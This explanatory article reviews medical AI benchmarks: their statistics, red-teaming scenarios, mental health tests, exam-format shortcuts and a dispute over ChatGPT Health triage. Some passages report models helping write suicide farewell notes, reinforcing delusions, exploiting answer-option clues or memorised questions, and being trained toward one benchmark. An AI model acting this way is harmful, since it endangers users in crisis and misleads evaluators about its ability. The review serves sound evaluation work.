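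The main score combines precision *P* (how much of what the plan recommends is appropriate) and recall *R* (how much of what is appropriate the plan includes):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Both parts give severe errors 24 times the weight of mild ones. The physicians scored significantly higher when they had access to GPT-5.4 or a free choice of resources than when they had to work without AI. Those who actually used AI had an even larger advantage, but this comparison wasn't randomised, so they may have been better doctors or had easier cases.

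The improvement was modest, and the assisted physicians still scored below the leading models working alone. They sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's.

In Kano, by contrast, following all the advice wouldn't have solved the problem. One likely reason for the difference is that the physicians and GPT-5.4 worked from the same detailed written case, whereas the model in Kano had only what the health worker had recorded. GPT-5.4 is also a newer model. The scoring also favours thorough plans, so a physician who wrote only the next two steps would lose points even if both were right.

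### How many cases a specialty score needs

Wu and colleagues report these harm rates for all ten specialties combined. With 110 tasks per specialty, separate scores would be very uncertain.

Suppose a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent cases right. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model scores 80% on 110 cases in one specialty, the 95% margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, so its true accuracy in that specialty could plausibly be anywhere from 72.5% to 87.5%. The margin for the difference between two such specialties is about 10.6 points, so a model that scored 84% in cardiology and 76% in neurology might be equally good at both.

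Comparing only the best and worst specialties exaggerates chance differences. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in all ten specialties, its highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 12 points on average by chance. A developer who saw that gap might spend months improving a specialty whose test cases happened to be harder.

The margin for NOHARM is much wider because its 110 tasks per specialty are 11 versions of ten cases. If a model misses an essential test in one version, it will probably miss it in the others. Wu and colleagues measured this similarity as an intraclass correlation, *r*, of 0.5 to 0.85, where 0 would mean that the versions were unrelated and 1 that they always produced the same result. The equivalent number of independent cases is roughly

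110 ÷ (1 + 10r)

which comes to between 12 and 18. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 18 to 23 points. NOHARM doesn't score simple accuracy, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a ranking of its specialties would mean little. Wu and colleagues allow for the problem in their overall results by treating each original case, with all its versions, as a single unit.

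Estimating the rate of rare errors takes even more cases. A model that made no severe errors in ten independent cases could still have a true severe-error rate of about 26%, because a model with that rate would make none in ten cases about 5% of the time.

The extra versions are useful for measuring robustness, but a precise specialty score needs more patients. A margin of error of 3 percentage points at 80% accuracy would require nearly 700 independent cases per specialty. Comparing two models within one specialty usually takes fewer because both answer the same cases.

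Testing more cases also wouldn't show whether a model scored low in a specialty because the specialty is difficult or because the selected cases were. If the allergy cases were harder than the cardiology ones, a model could score lower in allergy even if it would do equally well on equally hard cases. One way to check is to have physicians answer the same cases and see whether they also score lower in allergy.

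### Possible reasons for real differences

Some specialties are probably harder for language models than others, although current tests can't rank them. One possible reason is that models have less training text about some specialties. Far more people write about diabetes than about rare blood disorders, so a model may have learned less haematology than endocrinology. NOHARM doesn't test this conjecture. The closest evidence in the studies described so far comes from CLINIC, where all 13 models were less consistent in languages with less training text.

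Dermatologists look at rashes and neurologists test reflexes, while a text-only model depends on somebody else's description. Wu and colleagues say that their text-only cases may underestimate systems that rely on images. They also cite research in which models did well on exam questions with pictures without seeing the pictures. That research partly tests whether missing images hold models back, but it mainly shows that the wording of those questions gave enough clues to answer them. A patient who describes a mole as "a bit weird" gives fewer clues. Whether missing images explain differences between the specialties in NOHARM remains untested.

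The effect of omissions is better supported, because they cause most of the severe errors in NOHARM. If a model omits one essential action in ten, it makes a severe error in 10% of cases that have one such action. In cases that have three, it makes at least one severe error 27% of the time, assuming the omissions are independent. A specialty with more essential actions per case would therefore look more dangerous even if the model were equally likely to omit each one. The arithmetic follows from the scoring rules, but it is still a guess that differences in the number of essential actions make some specialties score worse than others.

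Performance may also depend on how settled the guidelines are. A model has probably read the same advice many times when guidelines clearly recommend one treatment, but when specialists disagree, it has read conflicting advice and the answer key may represent only one side. NOHARM is a poor test of this because specialists had to approve every case and its recommendations before it was included, which probably removed many of the most disputed questions.

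### Red teaming in nine categories

Red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for situations that make a system fail, provides some indirect evidence about guidelines. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 690 scenarios written by three clinicians. The scenarios could include complications such as missing context, conflicting details or a change in the patient's demographics. The study's nine "domains" are mostly types of risk, such as privacy, bias and medical errors, so its results can't show whether a model is better at cardiology than neurology.

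Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were at least 0.97 for following guidelines, about 0.96 for avoiding medical errors, 0.95 for bias and fairness, and 0.94 for clinical accuracy. Scores for legal liability, accountability, and medical coding and billing were between 0.79 and 0.83. Feier and colleagues conclude that models are most reliable when a task is well defined and the rules are explicit. The high score for following guidelines fits this conclusion, but billing also has explicit rules and its score was among the lowest. The study also didn't compare settled and disputed questions of equal difficulty, so it doesn't properly test the explanation.

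The gaps of one or two points between the clinical categories may be noise. If the scenarios were split equally among the nine domains, each domain would contain about 77, and the margin of error for a domain score would be about 1.5 points for GPT-4o and nearly 5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores varied more. The more than 150 subcategories would average fewer than five scenarios each.

The worst individual answers are more informative than the average scores. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called CALM v3 also scored zero at least once. Human reviewers found that the automatic grader tended to give too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step, for example when a user had suicidal thoughts or chest pain.

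All nine authors work at John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company. X-BAI had the highest average, 0.984. The list of tested models gives OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as the developer of most systems but gives no developer for X-BAI or the two versions of CALM, so it is unclear whether the company was testing its own products. GPT-5 came second and was also the automatic grader. Humans checked 10% of the answers, including all the high-risk ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.791, well below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.887. Because this result is so surprising, other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking.

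### Mental health as a separate domain

NOHARM's ten specialties do not include psychiatry, paediatrics or obstetrics, and general benchmarks contain few crisis or paediatric cases. A developer who needs a reliable score in one of these areas may have to use a test built for it.

Researchers can make a test for one medical domain by taking the relevant cases from a larger benchmark. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used the mental health conversations in HealthBench, with clinicians deciding which ones belonged. The leading models' scores were too close to tell apart, although the models differed in how often they refused to answer. A harder subset had only 119 conversations, and its margins of error were wide.

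OpenAI wrote new conversations for MentalHealthBench, a benchmark it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI says most earlier tests focused on emergencies, but people also ask chatbots about everyday stress, difficult relationships and how to support someone they care about.

MentalHealthBench has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 criteria, according to *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026). About 39% of the criteria are penalties that subtract points for errors, so a model can lose points for saying something harmful as well as for leaving out something useful. Dixit and Hosseini found problems with how some criteria combine several requirements, but correcting these changed the scores of four models by less than 2 points and didn't affect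 their ranking.

The benchmark is large enough to give a fairly precise overall score, but it may be too small to compare languages. If the conversations were spread evenly, each language would have about 110, the same number as in the calculation above. The margin of error wouldn't be exactly 7.5 points, because responses aren't scored simply as right or wrong, but small differences between languages would still be hard to interpret. OpenAI now includes the benchmark in its safety reports, such as *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026).

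Even within mental health, performance varies with the problem and the skill being tested. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) ran 33 models in 125 configurations through 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. Average scores out of 100 were highest for self-harm (92.3) and lowest for domestic violence (88.9). This gap is less certain than an average over 125 configurations suggests, because they all faced the same 200 cases. No configuration was best in every area. GPT-5.2 led on suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.5 on substance misuse and Claude Fable 5 on domestic violence.

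The differences between skills were much larger. The configurations averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring risk (asking the questions needed to understand the danger), where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. This matches the simulated consultations described earlier, in which models could satisfy the user without taking a full history.

K-Bench also gives a rough idea of how much experts agree. When two clinicians rated the severity of the same simulated patient's risk, they agreed 83.9% of the time for self-harm and 80.6% for domestic violence, but only 65.7% for suicide. The models did worst on domestic violence rather than suicide, which suggests that expert disagreement isn't the main reason for low scores. Four types of risk are too few to settle the question, however, and the severity ratings don't count towards the models' scores.

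Mental health results also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. The newer models almost never encouraged suicide or helped with it, and were better at connecting users with human support.

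Omissions still occur, though. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research from October in which chatbots were good at recognising distress but often failed to refer users to help. Such results may depend on whether testers use a consumer app or connect directly to the model, because some apps show a banner with crisis resources that a direct test would miss. Transluce found that, apart from these banners, the apps were generally no safer than the models tested directly.

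Many of the remaining failures in Transluce's tests happened when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Newer models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the writing was about the user's own plans, and in a few conversations they helped write farewell notes to loved ones.

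## Differences between tasks: exams, consultations, documents and research

A model's performance depends on the task as well as the medical subject. Some models handled suicidal users well in ordinary conversation but also helped write farewell notes. Most published scores come from exam questions, which differ from clinical work in ways that make a high score hard to interpret.

### What an exam question provides

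An exam question gives the model the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, and the task ends when the model chooses one. Models do much worse when they have to ask for the facts, as MedRoundsQA showed with simulated consultations.

Removing the answer options also lowers accuracy. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models 2,576 exam-style questions with and without the options. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each free-text answer matched the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options, and every model lost between about 24 and 40 percentage points. The two sizes of MedGemma, the only medical models tested, lost the most.

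Some of that loss probably comes from unfair questions, because one that asks for "the exception" makes no sense without its options. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company NAVER removed such questions when it made an option-free version of MedQA for training a medical model. But even a much smaller loss would matter in practice.

Models may also have memorized exam questions, which are widely available online. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by showing models only the answer options and asking for the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, though they may have inferred some of them from distinctive options. Models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without the options. However, most of each model's correct answers were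 to questions it couldn't reconstruct, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the score.

Scoring a model on a single answer also leaves out much of what a doctor does. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a Harvard study in which models named the final diagnosis accurately but were worse at differential diagnosis, or listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Doctors use this list to decide which tests to order.

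Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail. In PhysicianBench, a model works inside a simulated health record, where it has to find information, place orders and document what it did. The 100 cases have 670 checkpoints, and a case counts as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models from November, includes this test. Its ten highest-ranked models together failed 912 checkpoints, or about 14% of their combined total. If failures were independent, a model with that failure rate would complete fewer than 40% of cases with the average number of checkpoints. Failures probably cluster in the difficult cases, so the true completion rate would be higher, but still far below the 86% of checkpoints passed.

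### Altered exam questions

Changing the answer options is another way to find out what an exam score means. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them, and six models answered both versions in March and April 2025.

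DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points. (The article's text and its table disagree about which of these three lost how much.)

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. In one of their examples, the original answer was "Reassurance". To choose it, a model only had to rank reassurance above the other options. In the altered version, it had to reject all of those other options, even though one might have been a reasonable second choice.

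*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns that making "none of the above" the correct answer can require test-takers to judge each option true or false against every answer that isn't listed. However, *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students’ Confidence?* describes a study of 20 college-level tests in which such questions were only slightly harder than the rest. Added difficulty alone probably doesn't explain a loss of 38 points. Having physicians answer both versions would have shown how much of the loss came from difficulty, but the study that found the loss had no human participants.

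*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) kept the question and the wrong options the same and varied only the wording of the option for not choosing an answer. On cases published in *JAMA*, with the correct answer removed, GPT-5.2 chose this option about half the time when it was worded "None of the Above", in 25% of cases when it was "I don't know", and in 20% when it was "I need assistance". The three wordings aren't quite equivalent, although Guo and colleagues regard them as the same cautious choice. A model may rate one of the remaining options above the others, and "I don't know" would then be an odd choice.

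Models can also choose "none of the above" too often. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which used general rather than medical questions, models trained to reason step by step chose it 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time.

### The Illusion of Readiness

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider set of tests on questions that come with medical images, such as X-rays or photographs of a rash. Clinicians selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that should be impossible to answer without the image. Each has five options, so guessing would score 20%. The table shows the results for GPT-5, one of six models in the study.

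| Change | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the image where it is essential | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Reorder the options, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Reorder the options, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Make all the wrong options irrelevant, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
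| Make all the wrong options irrelevant, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Swap the image so that another option is right | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The irrelevant options are the best evidence that GPT-5 used a shortcut. They came from other questions, so they should have been easier to rule out, and with the image they were. Without the image, accuracy fell to exactly chance level. Harder questions can't explain this result, so GPT-5 must have been using clues from the original set of options, either because they hinted at the answer or because they were in its training data.

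The result from reordering the answer options is much weaker. Accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions out of 175, and the margin of error on each score is about 7 points. When the image was included, accuracy rose after reordering by almost as much. Gu and colleagues suggest that the rise may be due to chance but treat the fall as a sign that models rely on the position of the answer.

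Swapping the image changes the correct answer, so a good model should change its answer too. GPT-5 got about half of these questions right, well above chance, so it was using the image at least some of the time. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, because it often refused to answer and the scoring counted these sensible refusals as failures.

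### MedHELM's categories of clinical work

About 64% of evaluations of language models in healthcare cover only licensing exams and diagnosis, according to Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025). They built MedHELM to cover the rest of a clinician's work, including writing discharge instructions, answering patients' messages and finding billing codes. Its taxonomy has five categories, 22 subcategories and 121 tasks. When 29 clinicians sorted the subcategories into categories, they agreed with the researchers 96.7% of the time.

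The 2025 version tested nine models on 35 benchmarks, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | Benchmarks | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 10 | 0.61–0.76 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

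The gap between categories may partly reflect lenient graders. Three language models graded the free-text answers, while many other tasks, such as calculating a medical value, had a single correct answer. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that models are safer at writing notes than at administration.

Comparing models within a category avoids most of this problem. DeepSeek R1 led in patient communication, o3-mini led in decision support and research, and the two tied in note writing. Llama 3.3 scored 0.81 in patient communication, about the same as GPT-4o, but came last in administration. Overall, DeepSeek R1 had the highest head-to-head win rate (66%, against 64% for o3-mini), but o3-mini had the higher average score. Rankings within subcategories are less certain, because 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark.

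All nine models are now out of date. By April 2026, OpenAI was citing MedHELM as an independent test on which its newer models ranked at the top, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released its own test of clinicians' work, HealthBench Professional, that month. It consists of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while using a chat assistant. The conversations cover care consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Like the original HealthBench, it uses rubrics written by physicians. Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, so the official score adjusts for length. Some criteria are badly constructed, although Dixit and Hosseini found that fixing one common fault didn't change the ranking of six models.

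In April, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals, and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.20 36.1. Physicians who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

Newer models do considerably better. The table shows length-adjusted November scores from *InclusionMed* by type of work, with the median for its ten highest-ranked models.

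| Type of work | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Median of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment planning and implementation | 63.3 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| Research and teaching | 61.4 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 57.1 |
| Follow-up and monitoring | 72.3 | 85.2 | 61.8 | 58.2 |
| Assessment and diagnosis | 67.7 | 62.9 | 59.4 | 59.1 |
| Services and management | 91.2 | 84.5 | 74.6 | 78.5 |

GPT-6 Astra scored above 60 in every row, compared with GPT-5.4's overall 48.1 in April. All ten models were worse at planning treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. All ten were also better at communicating with patients (a median of 69.1) than at making clinical decisions (55.5). Their median for medical calculations was 47.0. MedHELM found a similar pattern in much older models. The pattern is more convincing here because every reply was scored in the same way, although the criteria for communication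 may be easier to meet.

Scores from different testers are hard to compare. *KMed-31B Technical Report*, also from November, gives 69.2 for Claude Opus 5 and 66.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used a different grader and did not adjust for length. It gives 49.3 for the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, while OpenAI reported 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in April.

### The effect of choosing hard examples

About a third of the conversations come from red teaming by physicians. OpenAI also selected for conversations that were hard for its own models, which made the hardest ones 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as they would otherwise have been.

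Including more hard conversations in a test lowers every model's score. For example, if a hypothetical model scores 20 on hard conversations and 70 on the rest, its average is 65 when 10% of the conversations are hard and 52.5 when 35% are. A score of 59 therefore doesn't mean that a clinician will find 41% of an ordinary reply wrong or missing.

The selection can also distort comparisons between companies. For example, an OpenAI model and a competitor might each fail 20 out of 100 conversations, with 8 failures in common. On just the 20 conversations that the OpenAI model failed, the OpenAI model would score zero and the competitor 60%, even though they were equally good on the full set. HealthBench Professional is much less extreme, because it also includes easier conversations and gives partial credit. But it should still be biased against the OpenAI models used for the selection and any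 later ones with similar weaknesses. It should also favour the physicians, because their mistakes played no part in the selection.

Other choices may have helped OpenAI, which designed the test and used its own GPT-5.4 as both the official grader and one of the models under test. Nobody outside the company can tell how far these effects cancel out, so the one-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April meant very little. Separate scores for red-teaming and ordinary conversations would make the results easier to interpret.

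Developers can also train a model for the test. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model from July whose training raised its score from 50.3 to 66.2. The developers used feedback from HealthBench to guide that training, so the gain may not carry over fully to other conversations. They abandoned an earlier version that raised the average to 60.1 but made some replies much worse.

### Whether one ranking predicts another

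If exam scores showed which model was best for other work, their artificial format would matter less. One way to check is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives scores for ten models that reason before answering, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and KMed-31B. MedXpertQA is a difficult multiple-choice exam, and HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original HealthBench. The ten models' scores produce the following correlations.

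| Tests | Formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA and JAMA Clinical Challenge | Both multiple choice | 0.94 |
| MedXpertQA and JAMA Clinical Challenge | Both multiple choice | 0.72 |
| HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional | Both conversations | 0.73 |
| MedXpertQA and HealthBench Professional | One of each | 0.32 |
| MedQA and HealthBench Professional | One of each | 0.24 |
| MedXpertQA and HealthBench Hard | One of each | 0.08 |

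Model rankings on one exam predicted rankings on other exams well, and rankings on one set of conversations predicted rankings on others, but exam rankings predicted conversation rankings poorly. Of the ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on MedXpertQA, an exam benchmark, and last on HealthBench Hard, which tests conversations.

With only ten models, these correlations are rough. The true value of the 0.32 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The MedQA scores are so close together, between 92% and 97%, that small differences determine the models' ranking. The two conversation tests use the same grader and tend to reward long replies, which may inflate the correlation between them.

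*InclusionMed* covers more models, 22 in total, and other kinds of work. The models' rankings on reasoning tasks have a correlation of about 0.65 with their rankings on tasks that require taking actions or producing finished work. The correlation is about 0.43 between rankings on work for health professionals and work for administrators. GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth for reasoning but twentieth for taking actions. GLM-5.3 ranked fourteenth for professionals and fourth for administrators, although the administrative score comes from only 75 cases and has a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

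Models can score very differently on tasks about the same subject. The ten leading models had a median score of 78.5 on the management questions in HealthBench Professional. On CHI-Bench, where a model must complete an entire administrative process, such as getting an insurer to approve a treatment, no model succeeded more than about 25% of the time. Part of the gap is due to scoring, since HealthBench Professional gives partial credit and CHI-Bench doesn't. Withholding partial credit is realistic for insurance requests, though, because an insurer won't approve one that is only partly complete.

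Training helps explain why rankings differ. *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites earlier work in which training a model on rubrics raised its HealthBench Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its MedXpertQA score from 22.4 to 17.6. NAVER avoided this trade-off by training separate models for exam questions, diagnosis and conversations, then combining them into one. KMed-31B scored 59.2 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 42.0 for the model it was built from, though some of that gain may come from longer replies. Both models scored 94.4% on MedQA, so a comparison based only on that exam would have shown no difference between them.

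## How the answer format changes the result: the ChatGPT Health triage dispute

Exams and conversations usually differ in content as well as format, so a difference in a model's scores could have several causes. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature for consumers, shows the effect of format more clearly because both sides used the same written cases. In February, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Another team then gave the same emergencies to six other models, and the under-triage rate ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format.

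### Sixty vignettes in sixteen versions

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it through its website from 9 to 11 January. According to their log, it ran on GPT-5 mini, which is now out of date.

They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only the symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then varied four details in each of these 60 vignettes: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion, and whether something such as insurance or transport made it hard to get care. Each detail had two settings, which made 16 conditions for each vignette and 960 responses in total.

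Statisticians call this a factorial design. Every setting of one detail appears equally often with every setting of the others, so a researcher can compare the 480 responses to prompts that include a relative's opinion with the 480 to prompts that don't, and race, sex and access to care will be balanced between the two groups. The design makes good use of each response, but all the responses still come from only 30 scenarios.

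Three physicians set the correct answer for each vignette using four levels: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) and D (go to the emergency room now). They chose a single level for half the vignettes and accepted two neighbouring levels for the other half, the "edge cases".

The message told ChatGPT Health to use only the information provided and choose one letter, even if it would normally ask questions first. The wording was also odd in places, with patients asking what "these results" might mean even in the versions that contained no results.

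The table shows the vignettes with a single correct level.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | | 64.8% |
| B, doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C, doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D, emergency room now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | |

When ChatGPT Health over-triaged level A cases, it usually recommended a scheduled doctor's visit and never the emergency room. Adding test results and vital signs cut over-triage at this level from 95% to 34%. Under-triage of emergencies was slightly higher with these findings (56%) than without them (47%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

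### Where the 52% comes from

Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought needed it. That figure is 33 of 64 responses, all from only four vignettes about two people.

In one case, a 36-year-old man with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used his inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health under-triaged him in 28 of 32 responses. In the other, a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes has diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged him in 5 of 32 responses, all in the version with blood tests. It chose C in all 33 of these responses.

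After peer reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate to 17%, and leaving out the asthma case as well lowers it to 3%. None of these is the true rate for emergencies in general, because it depends so heavily on which emergencies the tester picks. (The extra tests ran on 27 January, so OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.)

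The breakdown by medical domain in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement has the same problem. It gives an under-triage rate of 87.5% for lung medicine, but the only lung case with a single correct level was the man with asthma.

One reviewer also pointed out that most of the 16 variations hardly affected the answers, so the study effectively had fewer than 960 different tests. NOHARM has the same problem with its 11 versions of each case.

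The DKA result is still worrying, because even mild DKA is an emergency. ChatGPT Health recognised "early" or "mild" DKA from the blood tests but told the patient to see a doctor within two days.

### Relatives' opinions, race and crisis messages

A friend's or relative's opinion made ChatGPT Health more likely to change its recommendation in the edge cases. The recommendation changed in 8 of 240 responses without an opinion and 32 of 240 with one. Dividing the odds of a change with an opinion by the odds without one gives a raw odds ratio of (32 ÷ 208) ÷ (8 ÷ 232), or about 4.5. The published odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that allows for recommendations changing more easily in some vignettes than in others. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

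The study's abstract attributes this to family or friends minimising symptoms, but some of the opinions were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed an opinion, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the urgent and emergency cases with one correct answer, under-triage was slightly less common with an opinion than without one (13% against 18%), though the difference may be due to chance.

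The team that replicated the study provides better evidence that reassurance can be dangerous. They gave two other models the original messages about the man with DKA, in the version without blood tests. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended the emergency room in all eight conditions without a friend's or relative's opinion, but in only one of the eight conditions that included such an opinion. GPT-5.2 recommended it every time.

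The results for race and sex are inconclusive. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and white patients in 16 of 112, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. The data are compatible with a difference anywhere from about 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. The messages never said that a patient was white, so the test compared patients labelled Black with patients given no racial label. Women were under-triaged in 19 responses and men in 16, the same counts as in the race comparison, so that difference is just as uncertain.

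ChatGPT Health showed its crisis message, a "Help is available" banner with a link to a suicide helpline, inconsistently. For a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only his symptoms, and in none when it added normal blood test results, even though such results don't make a suicidal person any safer.

Across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern "paradoxically inverted" because the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. The evidence for this claim is weak. The banner appeared in 23 of 96 responses about patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method and in 16 of 96 about patients with a method in mind, but in each group all of these responses came from a single scenario.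 In their published replies to reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues also wrote that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

### One asthma case, with and without letters

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* is a replication led by David Fraile Navarro of Macquarie University in Sydney. The paper, which contains two studies, first appeared in March 2026 and reached its fifth version in October.

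The first used 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models averaged 63.6% with exam-style instructions and 70.1% with more natural messages and free-text answers. The team then ran the asthma scenario from this set 25 times per model in each format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Must choose a letter | Free text |
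|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Requiring the model to choose a letter seems to have made it recommend emergency care less often. In a smaller test on asthma and DKA, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 5 of 10 runs when it had to choose a letter. Adding a word limit, a ban on clarifying questions or an instruction to use only the information given did not change that result. When it could answer in free text, it recommended emergency care in all 10 runs.

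The 25 runs of one case show only that the result is stable for that case. Even in that case, choosing a letter didn't always cause the failure. When the team reworded the asthma message in a patient's voice, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter in 4 of 5 runs, up from none, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 5 of 5 to none.

### The original vignettes in four formats

The second study is a fairer test of the original result. The team took the 60 published vignettes in their basic form, with a white man as the patient, no relative's opinion and no obstacle to care. They rewrote each as a message a patient might send, keeping all the facts. A physician judged that 52 of the rewrites conveyed the same urgency as the originals, and the team replaced the other eight. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then answered both versions of each vignette, once with a required letter and once in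 free text. Two language models converted the free-text answers to letters.

| | Letter required | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Natural conversation scored higher in the first study, but here it scored 3.1 points lower than the original prompt. Switching to free text lowered the score by about 1 point with the original wording and by nearly 6 with the patient's wording. The patient's wording raised the score when the model had to choose a letter but lowered it when the model answered in free text. A tester who changed the wording and the format together would see only the 3.1-point drop and couldn't tell which change caused it.

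These differences are small and less certain than the published significance tests suggest. The tests treat every combination of model and vignette as independent, but the vignettes come in pairs about the same patient.

The team has since narrowed its conclusion. The paper's earlier title attributed triage failure to format, "not model capability". In the latest version, the team changed "not" to "not only" and stated that the evidence doesn't support its earlier claim that natural conversation fixes triage in general.

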